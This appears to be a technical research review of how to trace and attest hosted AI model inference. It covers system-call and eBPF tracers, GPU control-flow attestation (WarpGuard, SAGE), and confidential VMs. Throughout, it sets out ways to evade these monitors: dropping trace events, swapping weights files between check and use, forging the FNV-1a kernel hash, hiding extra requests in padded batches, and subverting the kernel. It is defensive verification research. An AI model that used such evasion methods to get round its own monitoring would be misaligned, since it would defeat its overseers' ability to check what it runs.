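When a server such as vLLM starts, the dynamic linker opens the shared libraries it needs and maps them into memory. The trace therefore lists the PyTorch and CUDA files in use, and an injected library appears among them. The server then starts worker processes, often one for each GPU. The clone system call can create either a process or a thread, so the tracer has to read its flags to tell which. The execve call starts a new program and carries its command-line options, which may include the model's name and a quantisation setting.

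The workers open the configuration, the tokeniser, the chat template and the weights. If a worker loads the weights with read calls, the trace contains the number of bytes each call returned. If it uses mmap, which makes a file appear as part of the program's memory, the trace contains the mapping but not each later access, so the tracer can't tell from the system calls which parts of the file the server used.

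To reach an NVIDIA GPU, the server opens device files such as /dev/nvidia0 and sends commands to the driver with ioctl, a general-purpose system call. A record of an ioctl call shows the process, the device and the command number, but decoding the accompanying data requires knowledge of that version of the driver. Many of these calls occur while CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform for GPUs, starts up. Ali and Case cite CUDA start-up as one reason a single call to PyTorch's loading function can generate thousands of system calls.

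Once the server accepts requests, the trace consists largely of network traffic and communication between processes, including remote addresses and the number of bytes sent and received. The most useful sign of weight theft would be a process that reads the weights and sends a similar amount of data to an unfamiliar address. ModelShield has a similar rule, which compares the bytes read from a file with those sent over the network, allowing for encodings such as Base64, which makes data about a third larger. Theft would be harder to detect this way if the weights were sent in small pieces over several weeks.

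### What happens without a system call

Arithmetic produces no system calls, even on a CPU. The lifecycle-aware study found that the overhead of tracing inference had little relation to model size, because a larger model performs more matrix operations without creating more events. A trace of GPU inference contains even less. After start-up, the CUDA library normally submits GPU kernels by writing commands into memory that it shares with the GPU, so most launches leave no record in a system-call trace. The trace also doesn't contain the values in GPU memory or the results of the arithmetic.

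Two servers could open the same 16-bit weights file, but one copies the weights to the GPU unchanged while the other first rounds them to 4 bits. If the operator asked for the rounding on the command line, the execve record contains the option. But if someone made the server round the weights by altering its memory after it started, the two traces could contain the same files, libraries and connections. A hash of the weights file would match in both cases.

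A trace from the operating-system kernel is good evidence of which files the server loaded and which other processes ran, but weak evidence that a particular output came from those files. It can also miss extra work inside the server process, because a hidden request may use the GPU without opening a file or starting a process. To check the computation itself, the tracer has to observe the GPU.

### Two monitors built for security

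The lifecycle-aware tracer and ModelShield are tools for finding malware in downloaded models. Some model formats, including Python's pickle, can run code when loaded, so an attacker can hide commands in what looks like a weights file. In that setting the model is suspect and the machine is trusted, the reverse of hosted inference. But both tools need a description of what a program normally does when it runs a model, and a verifier of hosted inference needs one too.

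The lifecycle-aware tool, RE-MOAT, uses ptrace and a list of permitted actions for each combination of framework and phase, such as loading in PyTorch. It also considers file paths. To compile the lists, the researchers ran 600 models they had generated and about 1,000 from the Hugging Face Hub, then checked each new type of action by hand. The five lists have only 4 to 21 entries each, which supports the researchers' main claim that models running on the same framework interact with the machine in similar ways.

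RE-MOAT separates the phases by sending a signal immediately before and after it calls the framework's loading or inference function, and it checks only the system calls in between. It completes imports and device initialisation beforehand. Excluding start-up removes noise, but a verifier of a model server would have to examine it too, because an attacker might substitute a library then.

RE-MOAT detected all 31 demonstration attacks in the study, including some based on a Keras weakness that was not yet public. The researchers then used it to load 77,974 models from Hugging Face. It flagged 23, and manual inspection confirmed that all of them were malicious, so there were no false alarms. The unflagged models were not checked, so the number of missed attacks is unknown. On another dataset, RE-MOAT made no errors under the researchers' own labels but missed 21 of 80 malicious models under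 the dataset's original labels. Most of the 21 only printed a message, which the researchers did not count as an attack on the machine.

On a laptop without GPU computation, tracing added about 0.001 to 3.2 seconds, and preparation took up to 2.3 seconds more. The researchers consider this delay acceptable for scanning files but recommend a mechanism with less overhead than ptrace for continuous monitoring.

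ModelShield combines eBPF with its framework wrappers and looks for known harmful sequences instead of departures from a list. Its 195 patterns include reading a private key and then sending data to an outside address. In one case, a repository was presented as a Qwen2 model, which would need about 300 megabytes of weights, but its main file was 10.2 kilobytes. The trace shows Python reading the file and starting a shell, which connected to a remote machine. Users had downloaded the model 108 times over three days, and none of the platform's scanners had flagged it.

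Across 145,000 models from three platforms, ModelShield found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. On a separate test set, it raised no false alarms on 252 harmless models but detected only 47 of the 84 labelled malicious. Of the 37 it missed, 23 ran without doing anything that ModelShield classed as harmful, and most of the others failed to run properly in the test environment. Ali and Case also ran several static scanners, which inspect a file without executing it, on 10,000 of the models. Those scanners led to eight confirmed malicious models, five of which ModelShield had found. ModelShield took a median of 12.3 seconds to analyse a model, including loading and running it, so this figure does not measure how much tracing would slow a server.

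RE-MOAT's approach is closer to what a model provider needs. Four of the programs that ModelShield did not flag wrote files with names such as "p0wn3d.txt" to locations it did not treat as sensitive. A list of permitted actions could flag such writes even if no one had classified them as an attack. Similarly, a server that reads an unexpected file is not running as intended, even if it does nothing with the contents. But a production server performs more kinds of action than a test script that loads one model. It writes logs, contacts other machines and may load new components while running, so its list would probably be longer and need more maintenance.

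### Profilers built for performance

Performance tools connect operating-system events more closely with the steps of inference. *ProfInfer* (Zou, Roy et al., 2026) attaches uprobes to llama.cpp, an open-source inference engine that runs on many kinds of device. One probe marks the start and end of each pass through the model, and others record each operation, such as a matrix multiplication, with the sizes of its input and output arrays. Tracepoints in the Linux scheduler show when other work interrupts an inference thread.

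From these records, the profiler can reconstruct the graph of operations the model performed. It can also read certain computed values from the program's memory. In a mixture-of-experts model, where each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks, it records the identifiers of the chosen subnetworks. The graph and these values are stronger evidence about the computation than a list of opened files, although the probes do not normally copy entire arrays.

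Zou and colleagues tested ProfInfer on small single-board computers, mainly with language models of about one to three billion parameters. They also ran a larger mixture-of-experts model, which takes up 8.9 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. Tracing every operation slowed decoding by 1.7% to 4%, depending on the features in use, and did not affect prefill. Tracing only whole passes and groups of operations caused a 0.1% slowdown. These figures don't show how much tracing would slow a cloud server handling hundreds of concurrent requests.

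The tests also show how a GPU limits library probes. With one of the GPU back ends, the function that Zou and colleagues would have timed only placed GPU kernels in a queue, and the GPU ran them later. They had to turn on that back end's own profiler to time the work. A uprobe on the queueing function is evidence that the program submitted an operation, but not that the GPU completed it.

eInfer, which Chu and colleagues presented in 2025, is aimed at inference spread over several machines. Zou and colleagues describe it as an eBPF tool that collects graphs of function calls while the engine runs, without changes to its source code. They criticise this line of work for not matching operations in the model to hardware measurements such as cache misses. That is a serious gap for someone trying to make inference faster, but it matters less to a verifier, who needs to know which operations ran.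 Production services also have tracers for performance faults. Wu, Chen and colleagues, in *StriaTrace*, from Alibaba and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, address sporadic slowdowns in online language-model services.

A profiler may be unsafe for verification even when its measurements are accurate. ProfInfer can switch off some of its probes to reduce the load if decoding falls below a chosen speed. This is sensible on a small device, but a host operator could exploit it by slowing the server until those probes switched off.

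### Lost events and late labels

A tracer's buffer has a fixed size, so if the server produces events faster than the collector reads them, the buffer fills and the tracer loses records. Ali and Case faced this risk because models can generate bursts of system calls, and their collector reads the buffer continuously to reduce it.

ProfInfer supports two kinds of buffer. The perf buffer lets the collector detect missing records, but it keeps separate records for each processor core, so the collector has to merge them by time into one sequence. The ring buffer uses less memory, but Zou and colleagues warn that it can lose events without reporting the loss. With all other features enabled, decoding slowed by 4.0% with the perf buffer and 3.1% with the ring buffer.

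Losing a few events among millions hardly affects a profiler's averages, but a single event missing from a digest makes an honest server fail the check. An attacker might also flood the buffer just before doing something forbidden, to keep it out of the trace. An eBPF program can detect failed writes to a ring buffer, count them in a map, and number the events so that gaps are visible. The verifier would then know that the trace was incomplete, but would still have to decide whether to reject the run.

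The record of an event may also arrive before it can be matched to the task that caused it. ModelShield gives each loading or inference call an identifier and stores it under the thread's number, so that system calls from the same thread receive the same identifier. When a thread starts another, the tracer copies the identifier to the new thread, but it doesn't always do so in time. Frameworks also reuse worker threads for unrelated tasks. The collector therefore assigns some identifiers afterwards, using the history of threads and processes. If every other method fails, it assigns the event to the model under analysis at that moment.

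That last assumption is reasonable for a scanner that tests one model at a time, but in a model server that handles many requests at once, a late label could put an event in the wrong request's digest. Krasnovsky (2026) describes a related limit in *Model Discovery for Virtual Chaos Engineering with Incomplete Tracing*, which used eBPF to map the connections between parts of web applications. The traces showed which services had called one another, but not which calls belonged to the same client request.

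### Checking a file before the server uses it

A weights file can change between the time a tracer hashes it and the time the server opens it. An administrator could put the correct file in place for the check, replace it before the server starts and restore it afterwards. The hash and path in the trace would still look right. This is called a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

A shorter version of the same race can occur within a single system call. When openat starts, the file name is still in the calling program's memory, so another thread can change it after the tracer reads it but before the operating-system kernel copies it. A security hook later in the call avoids this because it receives the file that the operating-system kernel has found. Security hooks also cover many operations submitted through io_uring, a newer Linux interface that lets a program request file and network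 operations without a separate system call for each.

The Linux feature fs-verity helps by preventing the file from changing after the check. It makes the file read-only and builds a Merkle tree over its contents. The kernel then checks each block against the tree when reading it from storage, and a tracer can record the tree's root hash when the server opens the file. This connects the hash with the bytes the server receives. fs-verity doesn't protect the weights once the server has copied them into its own memory or onto the GPU.

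Linux also has an Integrity Measurement Architecture, which can hash files when programs open or execute them. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) mentions it as a possible way to include the model file in an attestation, but notes that not all deployments do this. An attestation of a machine's startup may therefore omit the model it serves.

### Remote checks and the trusted operating-system kernel

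To turn a local trace into evidence for someone outside the machine, a system must protect the trace, send it and compare it with an expected result. Keylime, an existing tool, does something similar for a machine's state by repeatedly checking reports signed by a security chip against reference values.

*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes a closer match called AEGIS, which monitors AI agents on shared scientific computing clusters. An eBPF program records system calls, and a collector assembles them into bundles of evidence. A central verifier checks these against rules for the agents' behaviour, compares activity across agents and keeps a tamper-evident log. It can also have the cluster's job scheduler contain an agent that breaks the rules. The researchers ran AEGIS on a 256-core Linux machine. It shows that a remote party can check system-call traces, but it uses them to judge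 agents' conduct, not to establish whether a model server ran the intended model.

A brief literature search found no published system that hashes an operating-system trace of a production model server and has a remote party check the result. The search was narrow, and cloud companies do not publish everything they run, so such a system may well exist.

The security tools also rely on a trustworthy operating-system kernel. Ali and Case exclude attackers who already have administrative control of the machine, and Cui and colleagues trust the kernel, the eBPF system and the program that loads their tracer. eBPF itself has also had flaws, which matter even if the administrators are honest. Chen and colleagues found that the largest share of the flaws in their dataset arose while eBPF programs were running and interacting with the rest of the kernel.

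These assumptions suit a company that monitors its own machines for malware. On rented hardware, the host operator can detach the tracer or boot a modified operating-system kernel, so the trace needs protection that the operator's administrators cannot override.

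## Tracing the programs sent to the GPU

Most GPU kernel launches leave no record in a system-call trace, but a tracer can intercept them on the CPU to record what the server submitted to the GPU. It can also add code to the GPU kernel to record the path its threads took. This provides stronger evidence but slows the program far more.

### How a CPU program launches a GPU kernel

Programmers typically write GPU kernels in C or C++. NVIDIA's compiler translates them into PTX, an intermediate language, and then into machine code for a particular generation of GPU. NVIDIA's manual *CUDA Binary Utilities* (2026) explains that the machine code goes into a file called a cubin, which the compiler embeds in the CPU program by default. One program can contain cubins for several GPU generations, along with the PTX.

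The CPU program launches a GPU kernel by calling a function such as cudaLaunchKernel with the kernel, its arguments and the number of threads. The threads form blocks, and the blocks form a grid, so a grid of 32 blocks with 256 threads each has 8,192 threads. The arguments usually include the GPU memory addresses of the inputs, the weights and the space for the result. The CUDA runtime then selects the matching machine code, copies it to the GPU and submits a launch command to the driver. Lindenmeier and colleagues point out that the runtime does not check that the kernel it launches is the one the programmer intended.

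A trace of the CPU's instructions can't fill this gap, because the CPU treats a cubin as data and never executes it. If an attacker changes a multiplication in the cubin before the transfer, the CPU still runs the same instructions in the same order. The same is true if the attacker changes the number of threads per block or the pointer that selects the GPU kernel.

Probes on library functions provide more detail, but Zou and colleagues did not design ProfInfer to record the machine code. Its record of a matrix multiplication with the right dimensions could therefore come from either the genuine GPU kernel or an altered one.

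### Checking the path a program takes

Control-flow attestation shows a remote verifier which path a program took. Before the run, the verifier divides the program into basic blocks, which are sequences of instructions with one entry and one exit. It then builds a graph with the blocks as nodes and the permitted jumps between them as edges. During the run, a trusted component records the blocks the program enters and sends the record to the verifier. A jump that doesn't match any edge is evidence of an attack or a fault.

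Abera and colleagues introduced the method with C-FLAT and contrasted it with control-flow integrity, an older defence that blocks forbidden jumps on the machine itself. Control-flow integrity does not report which permitted path the program took, so a remote verifier cannot tell whether the program entered a privileged branch without authorisation.

C-FLAT checks a hash of the path. Later systems that check the path itself against the graph are often more permissive. Their verifiers accept either side of a branch if both sides are in the graph, even when the data should have led to the other one.

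GPU programs need such checks because code-reuse attacks work on them too. An attack by Guo and colleagues, which Lindenmeier and colleagues reproduced, exploits the predictable positions where each GPU thread stores its return addresses. A kernel that writes past the end of an array can overwrite a return address, and a hash taken when the GPU loaded the code would still match.

On CPUs, hardware features such as Intel Processor Trace can record branches with less than 5% overhead. Lindenmeier and colleagues know of no public equivalent for NVIDIA GPUs, so their system adds the recording code in software.

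### WarpGuard

Lindenmeier and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, published WarpGuard in July 2026. It traces the CPU program, the GPU kernels and the launches that connect them. WarpGuard uses NVBit to add its GPU recording code. NVIDIA describes NVBit as a research prototype that can inspect and modify the machine code of each GPU function when it is first loaded. NVBit doesn't need the source code, so WarpGuard also works with closed libraries such as TensorRT, NVIDIA's inference software.

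A GPU kernel may have thousands of threads, and a separate trace for each would be enormous. NVIDIA GPUs run threads in groups of 32, called warps, and the threads in a warp normally execute the same instruction at the same time. WarpGuard therefore writes one 16-byte record per warp at the start of each basic block. The record identifies the block, the warp, the part of the GPU running it and the active threads. When threads in a warp take different sides of a branch, the GPU runs the two subgroups one after the other. Each subgroup writes its own record, so the trace includes every path the warp takes.

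For each launch, WarpGuard records a counter, a hash of the GPU kernel, the grid and block dimensions, and the launch site, which is the place in the CPU program that made the call. The verifier's policy lists the kernels and dimensions permitted at each launch site. Lindenmeier and colleagues illustrate the need for this with a robot that has several vision models. An attacker could replace the obstacle detector with another of the robot's own models, one that rarely reports an obstacle. The policy would reject the replacement even though both models are genuine.

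The launch record contains none of the GPU kernel's arguments, so an attacker could keep the approved code and dimensions but pass the address of different data. Lindenmeier and colleagues exclude from their scope attacks inside the GPU that alter only data, and they trust the operating system and the GPU driver.

### What the prototype tested, and at what cost

Lindenmeier and colleagues tested WarpGuard on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer with 8 gigabytes of memory, made for robots and similar devices. In Guo's attack, a helper function returned into another function that the program should never have called. The researchers had added an unused call to that other function so it was already in the graph, and each block in the trace was therefore valid on its own. WarpGuard detected the attack from the forbidden jump between the two functions.

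This was the only attack tested on the prototype, which collects the CPU trace but doesn't check it, and whose launch-site policies are empty. The verifier prints the launches it observed, and a person has to check the list for violations. The claim that WarpGuard detects altered or substituted GPU kernels and manipulated dimensions is therefore based on reasoning about the design.

The GPU check also has gaps. The verifier accepts any destination for some indirect jumps and calls. When several parts of a program call the same function, the graph allows a return to any of them, so the check would probably miss an attack that redirected a return to the wrong caller.

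Recording at every basic block made eight TensorRT models run 15.5 to 120 times slower. ResNet-50, an image classifier, had the smallest slowdown and processed 20.5 queries per second. YOLOv3-Tiny, an object detector, had the largest and processed 0.22 queries per second. It produced 1.2 million records per launch, compared with at most 42,000 for six of the other models, and the CPU could not keep up. Recording only the start of each function reduced the slowdown to between 1.9 and 6.9 times, but can miss a forbidden jump within a function.

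Most of the overhead came from the instrumentation frameworks. Even when the inserted code did nothing, the programs ran almost as slowly as with full tracing. Chaudhuri's university lecture *NVBit* attributes the largest share of such overhead to executing the extra code for each instruction, and another part to compiling the modified GPU code. In one of WarpGuard's benchmarks, compilation alone took 63.7 seconds for a program that normally ran in 0.56 seconds. Compilation time would matter less on a long-running server, which compiles each GPU kernel once.

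A tracer that recorded only launches would not need to insert code into the GPU kernels, because NVBit passes control to a tool on the CPU at the beginning and end of every CUDA driver call. Lindenmeier and colleagues don't report the overhead of recording launches alone, but it would probably be much lower, since one launch can produce millions of basic-block records.

### Does the hash cover the whole GPU kernel?

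WarpGuard's launch policy depends on the hash that identifies each GPU kernel. Lindenmeier and colleagues describe an implementation in which this hash covers only each instruction's offset and opcode. That doesn't support the statement in their security analysis that the hash "covers all instruction bytes", which would mean that any change to the code changes the hash.

An opcode names the operation but not the registers, constants or memory locations it uses. NVIDIA's manual shows a disassembled GPU kernel with the instruction "FMUL.FTZ R5, R5, 0.5", where the opcode FMUL.FTZ multiplies the number in register 5 by 0.5. If an attacker changed the constant to 0.25, the result would be half as large, but the offset and opcode, and therefore the hash, would stay the same. The altered GPU kernel would also follow the same path, so WarpGuard's GPU trace would not reveal the change either.

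The prototype could still cover the operands if its code counted them as part of the opcode, but NVBit's usual function for reading an opcode leaves them out. In eunomia-bpf's *NVBit Tutorial* (2025), that function returns names such as "LDG.E" and "IMAD" without registers or constants.

The choice of hash function is another weakness. WarpGuard uses the 64-bit version of FNV-1a, and *The FNV Non-Cryptographic Hash Algorithm* (Noll, Vo et al., 2026) describes FNV as fast but not cryptographic. FNV-1a combines each byte with the running value by exclusive-or, then multiplies the result by a fixed odd number. Both operations are reversible, so an attacker could compute forwards from the start of a modified GPU kernel and backwards from the approved hash, varying unused instructions on both sides until a forward value matches a backward one. This takes about 2^32 (roughly four billion) attempts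 in each direction, which is feasible on an ordinary computer.

A SHA-256 hash of the complete instructions would solve both problems. Some call instructions contain absolute addresses that may change each time the GPU loads the code, so a tool would have to either hash the cubin before the GPU loads it or replace those addresses with stable ones before hashing.

### SAGE checks the code before it runs

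*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) hashes the complete GPU code before it runs. Its trusted verifier runs on the same machine's CPU, inside SGX, Intel's protected environment for programs. The hash function has to run on the GPU, which an attacker may already control, so SAGE must first establish that the checking code there is genuine.

The verifier uses a timed test. It sends the GPU a random challenge, which the checking code uses to compute a checksum over its own instructions. The code reads its memory in an unpredictable order and keeps the whole GPU busy, so an attacker has no spare capacity. Altered code would either give the wrong checksum or take longer. On an NVIDIA A100, the checksum took 0.4941 seconds on average, and Ivanov and colleagues set the limit at 0.4964 seconds. When they added one instruction that did nothing, the fastest run took 0.4966 seconds, just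 over the limit.

That test used a version of SAGE without one of its main protections, which is meant to stop an attacker from running an altered copy of the checking code while computing the checksum over an intact copy. The full design rewrites a constant in some of its own instructions as it runs, so the attacker would have to imitate every change. This rewriting left the GPU waiting for instructions, and it reached only 75% of its peak performance. Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge that the full version is less sensitive to added instructions, and they report no similar attack test for it.

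When the checksum is correct and on time, SAGE computes SHA-256 over a random value from the verifier followed by the user's GPU code. If the hash matches, the checking code calls the user's code directly, so nothing else can be scheduled in between. The user's code then runs at its normal speed. A large matrix multiplication took 215 million clock cycles with or without SAGE, not counting SAGE's initial check, which took about 757 million cycles.

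SAGE's hash includes the constants and registers that WarpGuard's appears to omit, but SAGE does not detect a return address that the attacker overwrites later. It also has to repeat its timed checksum test before running another GPU kernel. The test took 0.13 to 0.49 seconds in SAGE's two practical versions, so it would add roughly 40 to 150 seconds to a decoding pass with 300 launches. An inference engine could avoid this by combining the whole pass into one GPU kernel, but few are built that way.

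### One hash for the whole trace

WarpGuard sends its verifier the full trace. Lindenmeier and colleagues considered sending a single cryptographic hash instead but rejected it for three reasons. Computing the hash takes GPU time, which they found made real-time programs less responsive. With only a hash, the verifier also could not check the trace in parts or find where a violation occurred. Finally, it may be impossible to calculate all the valid hashes in advance when a program accepts arbitrary inputs.

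The speed objection is much weaker for a digest of launches alone, which the CPU can compute. Suppose a reply takes 500 decoding passes, each with 300 launches, and the record of each launch takes 64 bytes. The trace is then less than 10 megabytes, which one CPU core can hash in a fraction of a second. The other two objections still apply, so a verifier would need the list of launches as well as the digest.

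### Different weights and different batches

Neither team tested a language-model server, so the consequences below are inferences from how the two systems and GPU libraries work.

A launch trace is weak evidence of which weights the server used, because a GPU kernel runs the same instructions whatever the weights' values. Substituting an earlier checkpoint of the same shape can therefore leave the trace unchanged. Recording the kernel's arguments would add the weights' memory address but not their values. The trace might still differ, for example if the substituted weights produce a longer reply or, in a mixture-of-experts model, send tokens to different subnetworks.

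Quantisation is easier to detect, even when the server rounds the weights after loading them and the system-call trace looks normal. To save memory, the server has to keep the weights in compact form, which usually requires different GPU kernels for matrix multiplication. Those kernels would appear in the launch trace.

To identify the exact weights, the verifier also needs evidence about the data. One possible approach is to use SAGE, whose CPU verifier shares a secret key with the GPU after the timed test and can then authenticate the data it sends. A tool could also hash the weights in GPU memory and check that each launch uses the same addresses.

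The launch trace also depends on how busy the server is. GPU libraries choose a GPU kernel according to the shapes of the arrays, which change with the number of tokens in the pass. Suppose a kernel assigns each thread block a tile of 64 rows and 128 columns of the result, with one row per token. For m tokens and 4,096 columns, it needs ⌈m/64⌉ × 32 blocks, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, so 40 tokens need 32 blocks and 100 tokens need 64. The library may also switch to another kernel for the larger batch, which can change the rounding of the results. An honest server would then produce different launch digests for the same request at busy and quiet times.

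A single reference digest is therefore too strict. The policy for each launch site needs a set of permitted GPU kernels and dimensions, or a rule for deriving them from the batch size. A probe like ProfInfer's could supply the batch size, but the verifier would then depend on that record too. Servers such as vLLM reduce the variety by padding each batch to the next size on a preset list. They prepare the launches for each size in advance and submit them together as a CUDA graph. A tracer that intercepts only individual launch calls would miss these launches, so it also has to inspect the graph.

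A permissive policy can also let an operator hide work. In the tile example, 64 tokens need the same 32 blocks as 40 tokens, so an operator could add 24 undeclared requests to a decoding pass without changing that launch. Other operations in the pass, such as attention, might still reveal the extra requests if they use separate blocks for each request, but padding the batch could hide them there too.

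### GPU code compiled at run time

Launch policies assume that the verifier can examine every GPU kernel in advance. But frameworks such as PyTorch can generate and compile kernels at run time, and these kernels have no cubin in the original file. The driver may also translate PTX into machine code at launch, so a driver update can change the hash. WarpGuard excludes code generated at run time, and Lindenmeier and colleagues leave it to future work.

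A model provider could avoid the problem by compiling everything on its own machines, supplying the cubins and treating any other GPU kernel as a violation. It would then have to prepare code for every type of GPU and every input shape the server might use. The verifier could instead repeat the compilation and compare hashes. It would need the same compiler, settings and input shapes, and the hashes could still differ if the compiler times several candidate kernels and keeps the fastest, because two correct machines may choose different kernels.

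Tracing with NVBit also changes GPU code at run time, and a host operator could use the same tool to alter the computation, since NVBit can remove instructions and write new values into registers. In the eunomia-bpf tutorial, a user loads an NVBit tool by setting an environment variable when starting the program, without changing the program's file. A trace from the operating-system kernel would list the tool's library, unless the operator had altered that trace too.

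## Trusting a trace taken on the operator's own machine

Whoever controls the operating-system kernel controls everything that a tracer on the same machine depends on. An administrator could modify the kernel so that the tracer receives the approved file name whenever the server opens a different weights file, or could leave the tracer alone and edit its report before it goes out. Hashing the trace prevents neither, because the digest only keeps the operator from changing a false trace later. A signature adds little if the administrator can read the signing key from memory.

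### Which parts of the machine the verifier trusts

If the verifier trusts neither the host computer nor the GPU, a trace is only the operator's own account of what it did. It can still help find accidental faults, such as the dropped template parameter in vLLM, because the operator has no reason to hide them. Against a dishonest operator, the digest serves only as a commitment, a hash that binds a party to data it may later have to reveal. A verifier who recomputes the request on another machine may find that the committed values were wrong, but the evidence of cheating then comes from the recomputation.

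A company might also trust the host but not the GPU, for instance if it ran its own servers and rented remote GPUs. It could then rely on the host's record of files, processes and submitted GPU kernels, but that record would not show that the GPU ran those kernels or returned their true results.

Some processors can protect one part of a host from the rest of its software. SAGE, for example, runs a verifier inside Intel's SGX to test an untrusted GPU. The protected part can attest to its own measurements, but signing records from a tracer outside it doesn't make those records more likely to be true. A larger protected part, such as a whole virtual machine, can contain the operating-system kernel and the tracer. An ordinary GPU would still be outside, where the host's software may be able to read or alter the data sent to it.

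When both the virtual machine and the GPU are protected, the trace can follow a run from the weights file to the launch of each GPU kernel, and the host operator's administrators can't edit it. The verifier then has to trust the hardware makers and the software inside the protected boundary. Ali and Case and Lindenmeier and colleagues assumed that the operating-system kernel was trustworthy. Attestation aims to give a remote verifier a reason to trust it.

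### Measured boot and confidential virtual machines

Attestation starts with measured boot, in which each stage of start-up measures (hashes) the next before passing control to it. Code built into the processor measures the firmware, the firmware measures the bootloader, and the bootloader measures the operating-system kernel. Each hash goes into a register that software can extend but not overwrite. To add a measurement m, the hardware replaces the register's current value r with H(r || m), the same rule that produces a hash chain.

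If an administrator installs an operating-system kernel modified to deceive the tracer, the bootloader adds that kernel's hash to the register before running it. The kernel can then add further measurements, but it can't return the register to the approved value without breaking the hash function. The machine also keeps a log of everything it measured. The log needs no special protection, because the verifier can recompute the chain from it and compare the result with the register.

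In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, Li, Ma and Yan (2026) tested such a chain on a service that uses a secret LoRA adapter, a small set of trained weights added to a public model. In one boot they changed the service's program but kept the name it reported, and in another they changed the boot options. The verification policy rejected both boots before the adapter's owner sent the decryption key or the client sent any input. It accepted all three unmodified boots.

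Measuring a whole rented server this way would require the verifier to approve all of the host operator's software, including the hypervisor, which creates virtual machines and can normally read their memory. A confidential virtual machine lets the verifier avoid trusting the hypervisor. With Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and protects it against changes from outside. The host still creates the machine, supplies its disk and network connection, and can shut it down. When the host creates the machine, a component that the host doesn't control hashes its initial memory contents to produce the launch measurement.

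A launch measurement may cover less than the verifier expects. *Full Trust Alchemist* (Galanou, Lubitz and colleagues, 2025) notes that a basic SEV-SNP report covers only the virtual machine's firmware. The builder can extend the measurement to the operating-system kernel, its initial disk and its boot options by embedding their hashes in the firmware, which checks them during boot, but the measurement still doesn't cover anything the virtual machine loads afterwards.

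TDX provides extra registers for run-time measurements. On SEV-SNP, a virtual security chip can provide them, but if the hypervisor emulates that chip, the host controls the registers. Newer designs put the chip inside the protected virtual machine. Galanou and colleagues say this makes the designs less compatible with standard cloud services.

### The signed quote

The verifier first sends a nonce. Software in the virtual machine passes it to the hardware in a 64-byte field that can hold any data. The verifier then receives a quote, a report that contains the measurements and this field and is signed with a key that the processor's maker has certified. The verifier checks the signature against the maker's certificates, the launch measurement against its reference value, and the field against the nonce.

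The field holds 64 bytes, the length of a SHA-512 hash, so it can commit to any amount of data. A tracer could fill it with H(nonce || d), where d is an execution digest. The quote would then prove that software with a known measurement submitted d in response to this nonce. The hardware can't check whether d is correct. To trust d, the verifier has to examine the measured software to confirm that it records events correctly, and have some reason to think that nobody has subverted it since launch.

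A genuine quote can also come from the wrong machine. An operator could use one approved virtual machine to answer attestation requests while a different server handled the customers' prompts. Li and colleagues prevent this by including the public key for the service's encrypted connection in the data hashed into the 64-byte field. The matching private key stays inside the virtual machine, so a client that checks the quote knows its connection ends there. The hashed data also include a session identifier, the requesting party's role and a hash of the boot log. When the researchers altered these details in 18 ways, the verifier rejected every version.

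Old firmware can also cause a verifier to reject a quote. A quote identifies the version of the platform's security software, and the cloud platform in these tests reported an out-of-date version. A strict policy rejected all six quotes the researchers checked, so they wrote a more permissive one for their experiments. A model provider that rents its machines may face the same choice between rejecting quotes and loosening its policy, because it usually can't update the platform.

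### Extending the protection to the GPU

*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes how the confidential mode of NVIDIA's H100 GPU works with a confidential virtual machine. (A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is a hardware-protected environment of this kind.) Each GPU has its own identity, from which it derives a key for signing attestations, and a component on the chip measures the GPU's firmware. The virtual machine and the GPU encrypt the data they exchange. The virtual machine can also collect the GPU's attestation and send it to the client along with its own.

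Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by an AI security company and a model developer, also covers accelerators without such a mode. The CPU or hypervisor can reserve the accelerator for the protected environment, but the data then travels unencrypted and, according to the paper, this approach is not airtight. Even for accelerators with their own protection, the paper treats the accelerator as a single device and leaves links between accelerators out of scope. Those links matter for any model too large for one GPU, such as Kimi K2.

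Measuring the GPU's firmware provides no evidence about the weights or GPU kernels that are loaded later. These come from the virtual machine, so evidence about them has to come from the virtual machine too.

The protection also limits how anyone can trace the server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list breakpoints, traces and counters among the debugging features that a protected environment disables. Neither the host operator nor an auditor can attach a tracer from outside, so the model provider has to build one into the virtual machine before launch. The GPU also switches off its debugging and measuring features, so a profiler that depends on hardware counters may stop working.

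### Recording events inside the protected virtual machine

A launch measurement contains no information about processes started after it is taken. Galanou and colleagues fill this gap by putting the Linux tracing tools inside the measured boundary of an SEV-SNP virtual machine. In the setting they consider, several companies share the virtual machine, so the threats include its administrator and the other tenants as well as the cloud company.

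To protect the tracer's files, a small program hashes the main file system during boot and compares the result with a value in the boot options. The launch measurement covers those options, so it indirectly covers the whole file system, including the eBPF programs stored there. The file system is read-only, and dm-verity checks its blocks whenever a program reads them. dm-verity works like fs-verity, but on a whole disk image.

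The system then loads two eBPF guards at Linux's security hooks. One allows only a designated process, the policy enforcer, to load, list or change eBPF programs. The other restricts access to the directory that holds the logs and policies. An administrator inside the virtual machine therefore can't detach the tracer with the usual commands. However, the guards recognise the policy enforcer by its process number and run inside the kernel, so they would probably not stop an attacker who had taken over the enforcer or the kernel.

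In the main demonstration, the virtual machine builds software from source code. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) supplies the file hashes, while an eBPF program looks for the Git commands that download source code and records the repository and version. A component called the reporter creates a signing key pair at boot, and the processor includes the public key in a signed attestation report. When a verifier asks for evidence, the reporter selects the records for that verifier's workload and signs them together with the verifier's nonce.

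Checking a 2.6-gigabyte file system added about 2.6 seconds to the boot. After that, the system took about 12 milliseconds to produce a package of evidence on 12 small files, together with a policy hash and the relevant log entries.

The slowdown from recording varied much more. With IMA switched on, a single compilation of Linux took about 5% longer, and 64 at once took 62% longer. For the encryption library OpenSSL, the overhead was 3.4% with eight parallel builds and 58% with 64. The eBPF program added a negligible delay, but the comparison is uneven because the program records a few Git commands per build, while IMA records file accesses across the whole system. The eBPF program also reads each command's arguments at the start of the system call, which leaves it open to the race between threads described earlier.

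A model server opens most of its files at start-up, so IMA might slow it less than it slows a compiler. Galanou and colleagues leave machine-learning workloads to future work. They also exclude attacks that flood the system with requests, although a flood of events can make a tracer lose records.

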